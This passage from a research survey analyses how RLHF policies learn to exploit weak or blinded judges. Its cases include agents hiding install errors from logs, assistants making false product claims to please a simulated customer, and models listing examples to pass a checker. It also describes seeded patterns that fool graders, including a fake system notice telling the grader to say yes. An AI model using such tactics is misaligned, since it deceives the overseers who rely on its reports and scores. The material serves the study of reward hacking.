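Let Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) be the averages of these errors over the trajectories of a policy π. Lang and colleagues compare π with a reference policy, here the truly best policy π*, and define two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). The policy looks better than the best one, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
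- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but the policy achieves less.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting accounting for last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything.

They prove that if RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy must have at least one of these failures. For any policy, J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻. The preferred policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be larger, which requires more overestimation (Ē⁺), less underestimation (Ē⁻), or both.

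### A log file with the errors removed

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics chips. Success earns 10 more points and failure loses 5. The evaluator reads only a log file. The agent can add a few characters to its command to discard any error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses one further point.

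A log that mentions only the drivers has two possible explanations. The agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the evaluator thinks these are equally likely, it estimates the return at −2. An openly logged failure has a return of −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the apparent return by 2 while lowering the true return by 1.

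The table gives the average returns for two cases. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion: true return | Apparent return | 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: true return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
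| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should log its errors, but RLHF trains it to hide them. The evaluator then overestimates the resulting policy by 1.5 points (4.5 instead of 3.0), which is an example of deceptive inflation. The agent no longer benefits from hiding errors once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6.

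In the second case, suspicion causes the opposite problem, called overjustification. The installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But stopping looks like a hidden failure, so the evaluator underestimates it by 5.4 points. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt the installation with full logging. The evaluator judges this behavior correctly, but the true return falls from 1 to −2.5.

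A second example more closely resembles a test that never ran. The agent can install NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation leaves no message in the log. If the evaluator is 90% sure that the absence of a message means success, the agent learns not to attempt the installation, and the evaluator overestimates the agent's return by 4.5 points. The agent gets this credit without writing anything false. Lang and colleagues assume that the observations depend only on the state of the computer, not on the agent's claims, so their theorem does not cover invented reports.

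One possible remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator could not see. In four small simulations, this produced the best policy three times, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the first CUDA case. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so no number of comparisons can reveal how the evaluator values each possibility.

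### Rating advice before its consequences

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on these toy problems with simulated evaluators. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models in a similar situation, where the judge could not yet see the consequences of the policy's advice. The policy was a shopping assistant with a full table of product features. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who could not see it. The customer talked to the assistant, decided what to buy, and compared the service with that in another conversation.

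In one condition, the customer gave its verdict immediately, and in the other it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met its requirement. The true score was −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate verdicts, the customer's satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero. When the customer asked for a television with 8K resolution, this assistant falsely said that two of the three televisions had it. The assistant trained on verdicts given after the outcome correctly said that none did, and its true score rose during training. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern for restaurant and course recommendations, and people in a user study also made better choices with assistants trained on verdicts given after the outcome.

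The same judge gave the verdicts in both conditions, so this is good evidence that a missing field can teach a language model to make false claims. Liang and colleagues also argue that the simulated outcomes need not be accurate. As long as they do not depend on what the assistant said, the assistant gains nothing by raising the customer's expectations.

### Judges that check only the outcome

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a checker that tests a rule's predictions but not whether the rule is general. Each task describes some trains and says which ones go east. The policy must find a rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the correct labels, so a policy can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

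To catch this, the researchers test the same answer on a copy of the task with every train and car renamed but their colours and other properties unchanged. A real rule still works on the copy, but an answer that just lists the old names fails.

They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, one with each checker, for about 500 steps. With the labels-only checker, the labels-only score and the score on the renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The labels-only score then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed close to zero. There was only one run of each kind, but the checker was the only difference between them.

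Helff and colleagues also tested finished models. GPT-5-nano listed examples instead of finding a rule on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. Some of GPT-5's answers disguised the list as a rule, along the lines of "a train goes east if it contains this car or that car". Models they believed had not been trained on automatically checked answers never listed examples. But OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models that had such training also never listed examples. The paired training runs are therefore stronger evidence.

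In mathematics, a judge that sees only the final answer cannot tell a proof from a lucky guess. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's solution to a problem about pairs of functions. After two failed guesses, the model suddenly wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, checked only n = 1, and declared the problem solved.

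Researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards based only on its final answers, and another with a judge that read the whole solution and scored it against criteria written for that problem. The first model made 175 unexplained jumps to the right answer, which the researchers call miracle steps, and the second made 50. Many of these jumps may come from memorized answers. When the researchers asked for an answer with no working, the correct one was among the model's 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other flawed solutions.

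These results show that the second judge led to better reasoning than the first, but not that the first made reasoning worse, because the counts do not include the model that both trained models started from. Seeing the working was also not the second judge's only advantage, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its criteria and supplied the scores it was trained on. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the criteria from that of the stronger model.

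A model may also learn almost nothing from an outcome-only judge. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, and the researchers could calculate exactly which ones determined the decision. One judge checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. The model already got this right nearly every time, so all the answers in a group usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps carried no signal.

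Explanation quality barely changed, falling from 0.731 to 0.714 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two control runs with an exact judge of the reasons reached 0.838 and 0.905. It is therefore worth checking, before hiding a field, that the visible score still varies between answers to the same question.

### Tool calls and invented test reports

Evidence about hidden tool use is more limited. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded agents only for correct final answers, so needless tool calls went unpunished. During training, factual questions, which benefit from web search, always carried a label resembling a web-index reference. The agent then searched the web on 40.1% of simple arithmetic problems with the label and 0.9% of those without it. When another model also saw each tool call and deducted half a point for unnecessary ones, both figures fell to 0.2%.

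The planted label caused this habit. Agents trained without the label rarely made needless searches, even though their judge could not see the calls either. The agents actually ran the searches they reported, so the experiment shows waste rather than fabrication.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang et al., 2025) describes a more serious failure, where a research agent calls its search tools but ignores what they return. The paper proposes a useful test, which replaces the documents the agent cited with unrelated text and checks whether the agent's judgement of them changes. However, it mainly uses the test as a training reward for its own agent. Its main evidence about an agent rewarded only for format and correct answers is that the agent came to rely on fewer tools, which doesn't show that it ignored the results.

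None of these studies trained a policy against a judge that could read the policy's test reports but not see whether the tests had run, so it remains a prediction that a policy would invent test reports under those conditions. Overjustification in language models also remains a prediction, because none of the studies measured it. The nearest case to hiding sources from the judge is the story experiment by Wen and colleagues, but the policy in that experiment lacked most of the text too, so the judge's missing information was not the only problem.

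Invented tool results can have causes other than a field hidden from the judge. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined failed runs by 13 models and found invented tool use in 0% to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. It attributes these rates to the model and the software running it together. In 462 of 469 failed runs in which proprietary models made no tool call, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, and the software accepted the answer before running the tool. Researchers should run the starting policy in the same software before blaming a judge for invented results.

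### Restoring the hidden field

A judge that cannot see a step is easy to confuse with one that sees the step but misjudges it, because both accept the same bad answers. More information helps the first judge but may not help the second, as with the negligent and biased judges in the CodeNames study.

A judge that checks only part of an explanation can do more harm than one that never sees it. Arunkumar and colleagues tried both, and the partial judge checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing extra features never lowered its score, so the policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. Quality fell to 0.667 and 0.639 in two runs, lower than with the judge that saw no reasons.

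A paired test can separate the two problems before any training. For a judge that reads test reports, researchers could collect 100 pairs of identical reports. In each pair, one report comes with a log of tests that ran and passed, and the other with a log in which no test ran. The judge grades every report twice, once without the log and once with it, under the same instruction to accept only programs that passed their tests. The results might look like this for two hypothetical judges:

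| What the judge sees | Genuine reports accepted | Invented reports accepted | Difference (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only, either judge | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Report and log, judge A | 94% | 6% | 0.88 |
| Report and log, judge B | 90% | 75% | 0.15 |

The difference between the rates at which a judge accepts true and invented reports is Youden's index J, which also determines how fast a policy learns under random noise. Without the log, J must be zero, apart from chance, because the two reports in a pair are identical. Judge A uses the log well, so its errors without the log come from the missing information. Judge B accepts most invented reports even with the log. If a policy trained against judge B without the log learned to invent reports, researchers could not attribute this to the missing log alone.

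Restoring the field also makes the judge's input longer, and the added length alone could change its verdicts. A third condition, with irrelevant text of the same length, would show whether it does. The log must come from the software that ran the tests, because the policy could forge a log it wrote itself. Reasoning is harder to restore reliably because the policy always writes it, and a policy that remembers an answer can still make up tidy steps leading to it.

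After training, researchers should repeat the comparison on the variant's own answers, since these may fool the judge in ways the prepared pairs did not. The drop in acceptance when the judge sees the full record shows how much of the variant's reward depended on the omission. Helff and colleagues measured a gap of this kind between the two checkers.

The most direct test is to train a second policy by the same recipe, but with the field visible to the judge from the start. Helff and colleagues did this with their renaming checker, and Liang and colleagues did it by showing the customer the outcome. Yang and colleagues also added a new penalty when they revealed the tool calls, and Mang and colleagues added new grading criteria when they revealed the working, so neither comparison isolates the effect of hiding the field.

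## Making the judge ignore one quality, such as factual accuracy or safety

Researchers can change a judge's rubric so that the judge gives no credit for one quality, even though it still sees everything the policy did. The effect of training on that quality then depends on what the other criteria reward.

### Blinding a rubric

The usual rubric reward is a weighted sum. The judge decides whether an answer y meets each criterion k, and the verdict gₖ is 1 or 0. With wₖ as the criterion's weight, the reward is

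R(y) = Σ wₖ gₖ(y) / Σ wₖ

Researchers can make the judge ignore accuracy by deleting the accuracy criterion from its rubric, setting the criterion's weight to zero, or giving every answer full credit for it. Suppose completeness has a weight of 5, clarity 3 and accuracy 2. A complete, clear but false answer earns 8/10 under the full rubric, 8/8 after deletion and 10/10 with automatic credit.

GRPO cancels these differences in level and scale, so all three methods give the same advantages if the other verdicts stay the same. The advantages can differ when the reward has other parts. For example, automatic credit narrows the range of rubric scores, so a fixed penalty for unfinished answers has a larger relative effect.

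If the judge reads the whole rubric at once, deleting one criterion can also change its verdicts on the others. A cleaner method is to have the judge grade the full rubric and then have a program overwrite its verdict on that criterion.

Some judges give automatic credit without any such change. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had another model delete the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the editing model deleted only generic statements, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively.

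A judge that ignores accuracy gives the same score to two answers that differ only in whether a figure is right, while a judge that rewards inaccuracy scores the wrong one higher. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured a judge's preferences before training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by 0.3 points, less than a harmless paraphrase did, so the judge ignored it. But the judge rewarded naming an extra item without analysing it, which added 7.3 points.

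### What happens to the ignored quality

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer y to a certain question. A simple model of training tilts these probabilities towards answers with a high reward:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(βR(y)) / Z(β)

Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger β means stronger training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that this is the only policy that maximizes the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy.

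Let F(y) be the ignored quality. Its average under the tilted policy is Σ F(y)π_β(y). Differentiating exp(βR) with respect to β brings down a factor of R, and differentiating 1/Z subtracts the average reward. The average of F therefore changes at the rate

dE[F]/dβ = E[F(R − E[R])] = E[FR] − E[F]E[R] = Cov(F, R)

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same relation. Accuracy falls when higher-reward answers tend to be less accurate, even if the judge does not score accuracy.

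Because R is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one part for each criterion. With weights that add up to 1,

Cov(F, R) = Σ wₖ Cov(F, gₖ)

A criterion with weight w that measures a quality F perfectly contributes w × Var(F), which is never negative, so it can only push F up. Blinding the judge to F removes that push, and rewarding the opposite of F turns it into an equally strong downward push. After blinding, F can rise, fall or stay level, depending on its covariance with the remaining criteria.

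The covariance must be measured across different answers to the same question, because the policy controls only its answers. It also changes as the policy changes, so a quality can rise and then fall, as the gold score did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. GRPO follows the formula only approximately, so the covariance predicts the direction of a change better than its speed.

### A worked example

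Suppose a policy answers a question about a drug in one of three ways:

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| General | 50% | 90% |
| Detailed, without a source | 30% | 40% |
| Detailed, quoting a source | 20% | 90% |

The policy's answers are accurate 75% of the time. One judge gives detailed answers 1 point and all others 0, regardless of accuracy. Half the answers are detailed, and 60% of those are accurate, so the covariance between accuracy and reward is 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.75) = −0.075. Training on this reward makes the policy less accurate because its confident details are often wrong.

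A second judge gives 1 point for detail and 3 for quoting a source. It doesn't check accuracy either, but the covariance between accuracy and quoting a source is 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.75) = +0.03. The covariance between accuracy and the judge's score is −0.075 + 3 × 0.03 = +0.015, so accuracy rises.

| Strength of training (β) | Accuracy, detail only | Accuracy, detail and source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
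| 1 | 68.1% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 63.6% | 89.8% |

The second judge protects accuracy only while the quotations are real. If the policy learns to invent them, quoting a source no longer correlates with accuracy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes this kind of failure in a traffic simulation. The proxy reward correlated with the true reward under ordinary driving. But the optimized policy stopped cars indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers rarely do, and the correlation no longer held.

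### Leaving out one kind of safety at a time

The most direct test of blinding comes from Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*. They trained AI agents that use software tools, with a reward that combines four dimensions:

- Tool-use safety covers avoiding unauthorized tools and unsafe sequences of actions.
- Argument safety covers giving the tools correct and harmless inputs.
- Response safety covers what the agent finally tells the user.
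- Helpfulness covers completing legitimate tasks.

The researchers trained one agent on the full reward and four others on rewards with one dimension removed. The safety score below is 100 minus the average risk on four benchmarks, and the utility score measures how well the agent calls functions. The agent trained on the full reward has the same scores as Qwen3-8B in the main experiment, so the table also includes Qwen3-8B's scores before training.

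| Reward | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.3 | 83.7 |
| All four dimensions | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Without response safety | 72.1 | Nearly unchanged |
| Without tool-use safety | 78.4 | Nearly unchanged |
| Without argument safety | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Without helpfulness | Slightly higher | 77.4 |

Removing response safety from the judge's criteria did the most harm, but the agent was still much safer than the untrained model. The remaining criteria evidently rewarded many of the same things, as the source criterion did in the worked example. So training against a judge that ignores one kind of safety doesn't necessarily produce an unsafe model.

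Removing the argument safety dimension from the judge raised the safety score by 6.2 points and lowered utility by 3.8 points. Loye and colleagues suggest that the agent only appeared safer on the benchmarks, while getting less guidance on whether its inputs to tools were appropriate. The dimension also covers correctness, so the effect of removing it is hard to predict from its name.

The removals were unusually clean because programs checked every criterion except whether the agent had refused, and deleting one program doesn't change the results of the others. However, the scores appear to come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

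### More complete answers with more false claims

Rubrics can also neglect a quality by accident. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, each with its own rubric. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of its verdicts. When the panel used the rubrics to compare answers from the trained and untrained models, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

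| Quality, rated 1 to 7 without a rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style. Only 3.6% required the judge to check that the answer was correct. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training.

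Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the presence criteria contained more false claims (a correlation of +0.20), but also more claims overall (+0.44). The correlation between the number of criteria met and the error rate, the share of claims that were false, was close to zero. The panel had instructions to count false claims when rating factual correctness, so longer answers could get worse ratings without having a higher error rate. A specification for a judge blind to accuracy should therefore state whether "less accurate" means more false claims or a higher error rate.

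Pooling all the questions hid the relationship between rubric scores and false claims. Hard questions led to both more errors and lower scores, so higher scores seemed to go with fewer false claims, or to be unrelated to them. Mahmoud and colleagues had to compare answers to the same question over the course of training, as the covariance formula requires.

These results are correlational. The researchers ran each training configuration only once and didn't train a comparison model with more weight on correctness.

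### Restoring a criterion may change little

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, ran a similar experiment in the other direction. They used the same starting model and medical data, but added two general criteria to each rubric, that every claim be correct and that every part of the answer be necessary. Factual correctness fell from 4.90 before training to 3.77 with the standard rubric and 3.76 with the added criteria.

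They had more success with a reward that checks the answer sentence by sentence. It calculates precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary, and recall, the weighted share of the rubric that the answer covers. In its simplest form, the reward is their harmonic mean:

R = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 0.9 is 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. A policy therefore can't make up for poor precision by covering more of the rubric. Factual correctness ended at 4.81, close to its starting value.

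The harmonic mean probably doesn't explain most of this improvement. With an ordinary average of the same two measures, Ryu and colleagues got slightly higher precision (55.3% instead of 53.2%) and lower recall (26.2% instead of 32.5%). Checking every sentence and giving the result a large weight in the reward seems to have mattered more for accuracy.

If adding an accuracy criterion to a long rubric barely affects the policy, deleting one may also do little. In a blinding experiment, the control trained with the full rubric could then be as inaccurate as the blinded variant. Before removing a criterion, researchers should check that training with the full rubric improves, or at least maintains, the quality that criterion covers.

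### How the criteria are combined

A weighted sum lets a policy make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model trained this way answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. It failed both physician-written criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

The study kept the wording of the medical criteria and changed how the judge combined them. It then scored the trained models on appropriateness, using physicians' criteria held out from training, and on coverage, using more detailed, case-specific criteria. The results are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training seeds.

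| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a limit that made answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Credit only when all criteria in a group hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing the combination recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. But every trained model still scored well below the untrained one, so the combination explains only part of the loss. The effect also varied by task. In a comparison across four subjects, weighted sums lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

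Grouping criteria reduces the reward for meeting only the easy ones. If the criteria in a group are met independently, making one more likely to be met raises the expected reward in proportion to the probability that all the others are met. For example, mentioning one more symptom adds almost no reward when the answer usually leaves out the emergency referral in the same group.

Qualities given equal weight can still have unequal influence on training. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted chat criteria into five dimensions. Training on the original weighted sum gave an average score of 67.4 on a chat benchmark late in training. An equal average of the five dimension scores gave 64.8, because dimensions whose scores varied more between answers had more influence. Rescaling each dimension to the same spread within each group of answers before averaging gave 72.5.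 By the same logic, a judge can in effect ignore a heavily weighted criterion if nearly all answers get the same verdict on it.

### Judges blind to accuracy or harm

None of these experiments removed factual accuracy from an otherwise unchanged judge. Results are clearer for the reverse case, in which the judge rewards accuracy and ignores something else. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewarded a model only for the share of its claims that were correct. This share rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons, apparently because some facts were less relevant to the question.

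In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model penalized for factual errors learned to give brief, uninformative answers, which contain few errors. Tripling the KL penalty prevented this. In the covariance model, a stronger penalty means a smaller β, so the ignored quality has less time to drift.

Assistants trained only to be helpful are an early precedent for making the judge ignore harmlessness. Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises its answers according to written principles, started from such an assistant, which typically gave harmful answers to harmful requests. Raters who judge only helpfulness have reason to prefer answers that comply, so more harmful answers to those requests tend to get higher rewards.

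*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) proves that rewarding verifiably correct answers doesn't change safety if safety and success are statistically independent. If they are not, their covariance limits how far safety can drift. That covariance is likely to be much weaker in subjects such as mathematics, but the proof doesn't show that safety and success are independent in practice.

Safety can also improve without a separate criterion for it. In their medical experiment, Ryu and colleagues found that the standard rubric lowered the safety rating from 5.46 to 4.98, while the sentence-by-sentence reward raised it to 6.06. They say their method does not teach safety directly. However, Mahmoud and colleagues found that safety disclaimers made up 8.4% of the weight in rubrics from the same medical collection, so the reward did partly measure safety. The standard rubric also rewarded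 disclaimers, which suggests that most of the gain came from requiring correct and necessary sentences.

### Checking that only one quality is gone

Deleting the accuracy criterion from a judge's rubric may leave other criteria that depend on accuracy, such as "gives sound advice". In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), models playing experts rate every criterion against every objective on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers could use similar ratings to find criteria that overlap with the one they want to remove.

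After researchers remove the accuracy criterion, a judge might still penalize a false answer by marking it down for clarity. This is a halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one quality affects its scores for others, even when the criteria are worded distinctly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this in essay grading and found an average residual correlation of 0.26 between scores for different traits, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) grades one criterion at a time in its main runs to limit such effects.

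Researchers could use edited answers to test what the blinded judge still responds to. They could take 100 answers, make three versions of each, one with a wrong dose, one without a required warning and one paraphrased, and score them with the full and blinded judges. The table shows hypothetical average score changes if accuracy has a fifth of the weight and a program automatically gives credit for it.

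| Edit | Full judge | Only accuracy removed | Accuracy still affects clarity | Warnings also ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | −0.20 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Warning deleted | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full judge needs the same test, because its verdicts may already depend very little on the quality being removed. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with small edits to meaning or style. On scales from 0 to 1, they scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts stable when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding to changes in meaning. If the full judge barely reacts to a factual error such as a wrong dose, removing the accuracy criterion will have little effect on its verdicts.

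Researchers also need to confirm that the edits changed only what they were meant to. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a consistency score for the whole rubric can't replace correct labels for each criterion.

Overlap between dimensions can also hide a decline during training. In the chat experiment by Xia and colleagues, the score for communication style stayed roughly level under the original weighted sum. They then used linear regression to remove the part of each dimension's score that was predictable from the other dimensions, and the remaining score for communication style was clearly falling. Training samples showed that this was because the policy was padding its answers with irrelevant or repetitive content. Its scores on the conciseness criteria, which made up about a third of that dimension's weight, were falling steadily.

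## Predicting and confirming which flaw the model learned

Researchers who weaken a judge know which mistakes the policy could exploit, but not which it will. The policy may never find the planned mistake, as in two of the eight biased settings Wang and colleagues tried, or it may find a different one first. Measurements before training can predict this well, but researchers still have to confirm afterwards what the policy learned.

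### Counting rewarded examples

Lyu and colleagues based their forecasts on exposure, which they express as the number of times per training step that the judge is likely to reward a pattern:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of answers in each step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate on that pattern. Each step in their experiments used 256 answers. If the policy produces a pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is

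256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1

The lowest exposure at which exploitation occurred in their main runs was 1.92, so this pattern could well spread.

The researchers studied 14 patterns already known to fool judges, including a lone "{", random characters, the words "Thought process:" and a fake system notice telling the grader to say yes. No pattern's exposure could have reached 0.03 without preparation, so they seeded the patterns by substituting them for some of the 2,000 correct answers used for fine-tuning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these doses across three random seeds so that every pattern got every dose once, whether or not the judges tended to accept it.

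Before training, the researchers had each judge grade the patterns on 471 problems. They also sampled 4,000 answers from each fine-tuned policy on each set of problems. This sample is large enough to find any pattern likely to matter, because a pattern can reach an exposure of 1.92 only if the policy produces it at least 0.75% of the time, or about 30 times in 4,000 answers.

| Main runs | Judges | Problems | Number of runs |
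|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4 | Hard and easy | 24 |
| Held-out judges | 3 | Hard | 9 |
| Control without seeding | 1 of the core judges | Hard | 3 |

Exploitation began in 12 of these 36 runs, according to the 5-point rule in the sample specification. The table compares exposure with its two components. AUC here is the probability that a pattern the policy exploited scores higher than one it did not exploit.

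| Measure before training | Runs in which the top-ranked pattern was the first exploited | AUC in the core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The false positive rate alone is thus nearly as good for identifying which patterns are at risk, but much worse for identifying which one the policy will exploit first. The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% balanced accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

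Exploitation also began sooner when exposure was higher. Lyu and colleagues fitted the first onset in each run with a formula equivalent to

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

For an exposure of 3.1, the predicted onset of exploitation is just before step 90, with a 90% window from roughly step 47 to step 165. By the time exploitation began, the judge had typically rewarded the pattern several hundred times (234 to 804).

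These results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 12 runs with exploitation share only three fine-tuned starting points. The detectors cover only the 14 known patterns, so they could miss others that larger policies might find.

### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues then made ten more runs, recording their predictions before each one. In six of these runs, they seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs in which the policy produced one pattern more often but the judge accepted the other more readily. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

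| Pair | Pattern | Share of answers | Accepted by judge | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim that an advanced algorithm confirmed the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | Claim that certain theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| 3 | Claim that certain theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
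| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Every onset fell within the predicted window but was 27% to 38% earlier than the central estimate. The researchers had dropped another pair because resampling their measurements often changed which pattern they expected to come first, so the test covers only pairs with a clear prediction.

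In the other four runs, a program blocked one pattern to simulate a patch to the judge. Exposure predicted which pattern the policy exploited first in three of these runs, while the false positive rate alone predicted it in none. In two of the runs, the blocked pattern was the one the policy had exploited first before the block. Blocking it delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, and then the policy exploited a different pattern. Researchers who add a weakness to an existing judge therefore also need to measure the loopholes the judge already has.

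### Hard problems and later takeovers

The core runs included 12 pairs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. No pair showed the reverse. Some patterns on easy problems did not spread despite exposures as high as 9.4.

Under GRPO, a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. If q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, the pattern's average advantage is approximately

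(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers early in training, so a pattern that they accept 60% of the time has an average advantage of (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.40 = +1.0. On easy problems, they accepted about 64% of answers, so the same pattern has an average advantage of (0.60 − 0.64) / 0.48 ≈ −0.08. Training therefore discourages the pattern on easy problems, even though the judges accept it just as often there.

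Multiplying this advantage by the pattern's frequency gives a score that also ranked all 12 winners first and raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993. Lyu and colleagues treat the score as a secondary analysis, but it helps explain the one wrong prediction among the patched runs, where the judge accepted the expected pattern 30% of the time but also accepted 26% of answers overall.

The same formula may explain why a second pattern can take over later. In the table's second pair, the judge accepts "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. Once most answers consist of "{", q is close to 0.69, so "Thought process:" has an average advantage of about (0.86 − 0.69) / 0.46 ≈ +0.37. "Thought process:" began to spread 10 steps after "{" in one run and 130 steps after in the other, and it had replaced "{" in both by step 300.

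Six runs had a later onset of this kind, and in each of them the judge accepted the later pattern at a higher rate than the first. A takeover also requires the policy to keep producing the second pattern. In one run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had disappeared from the policy's answers, and the first pattern remained dominant. Exposure therefore predicts the first flaw but not necessarily the flaw in the finished model. Researchers who want a model with the first flaw should save a copy soon after onset.

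### Seeding a rare behaviour

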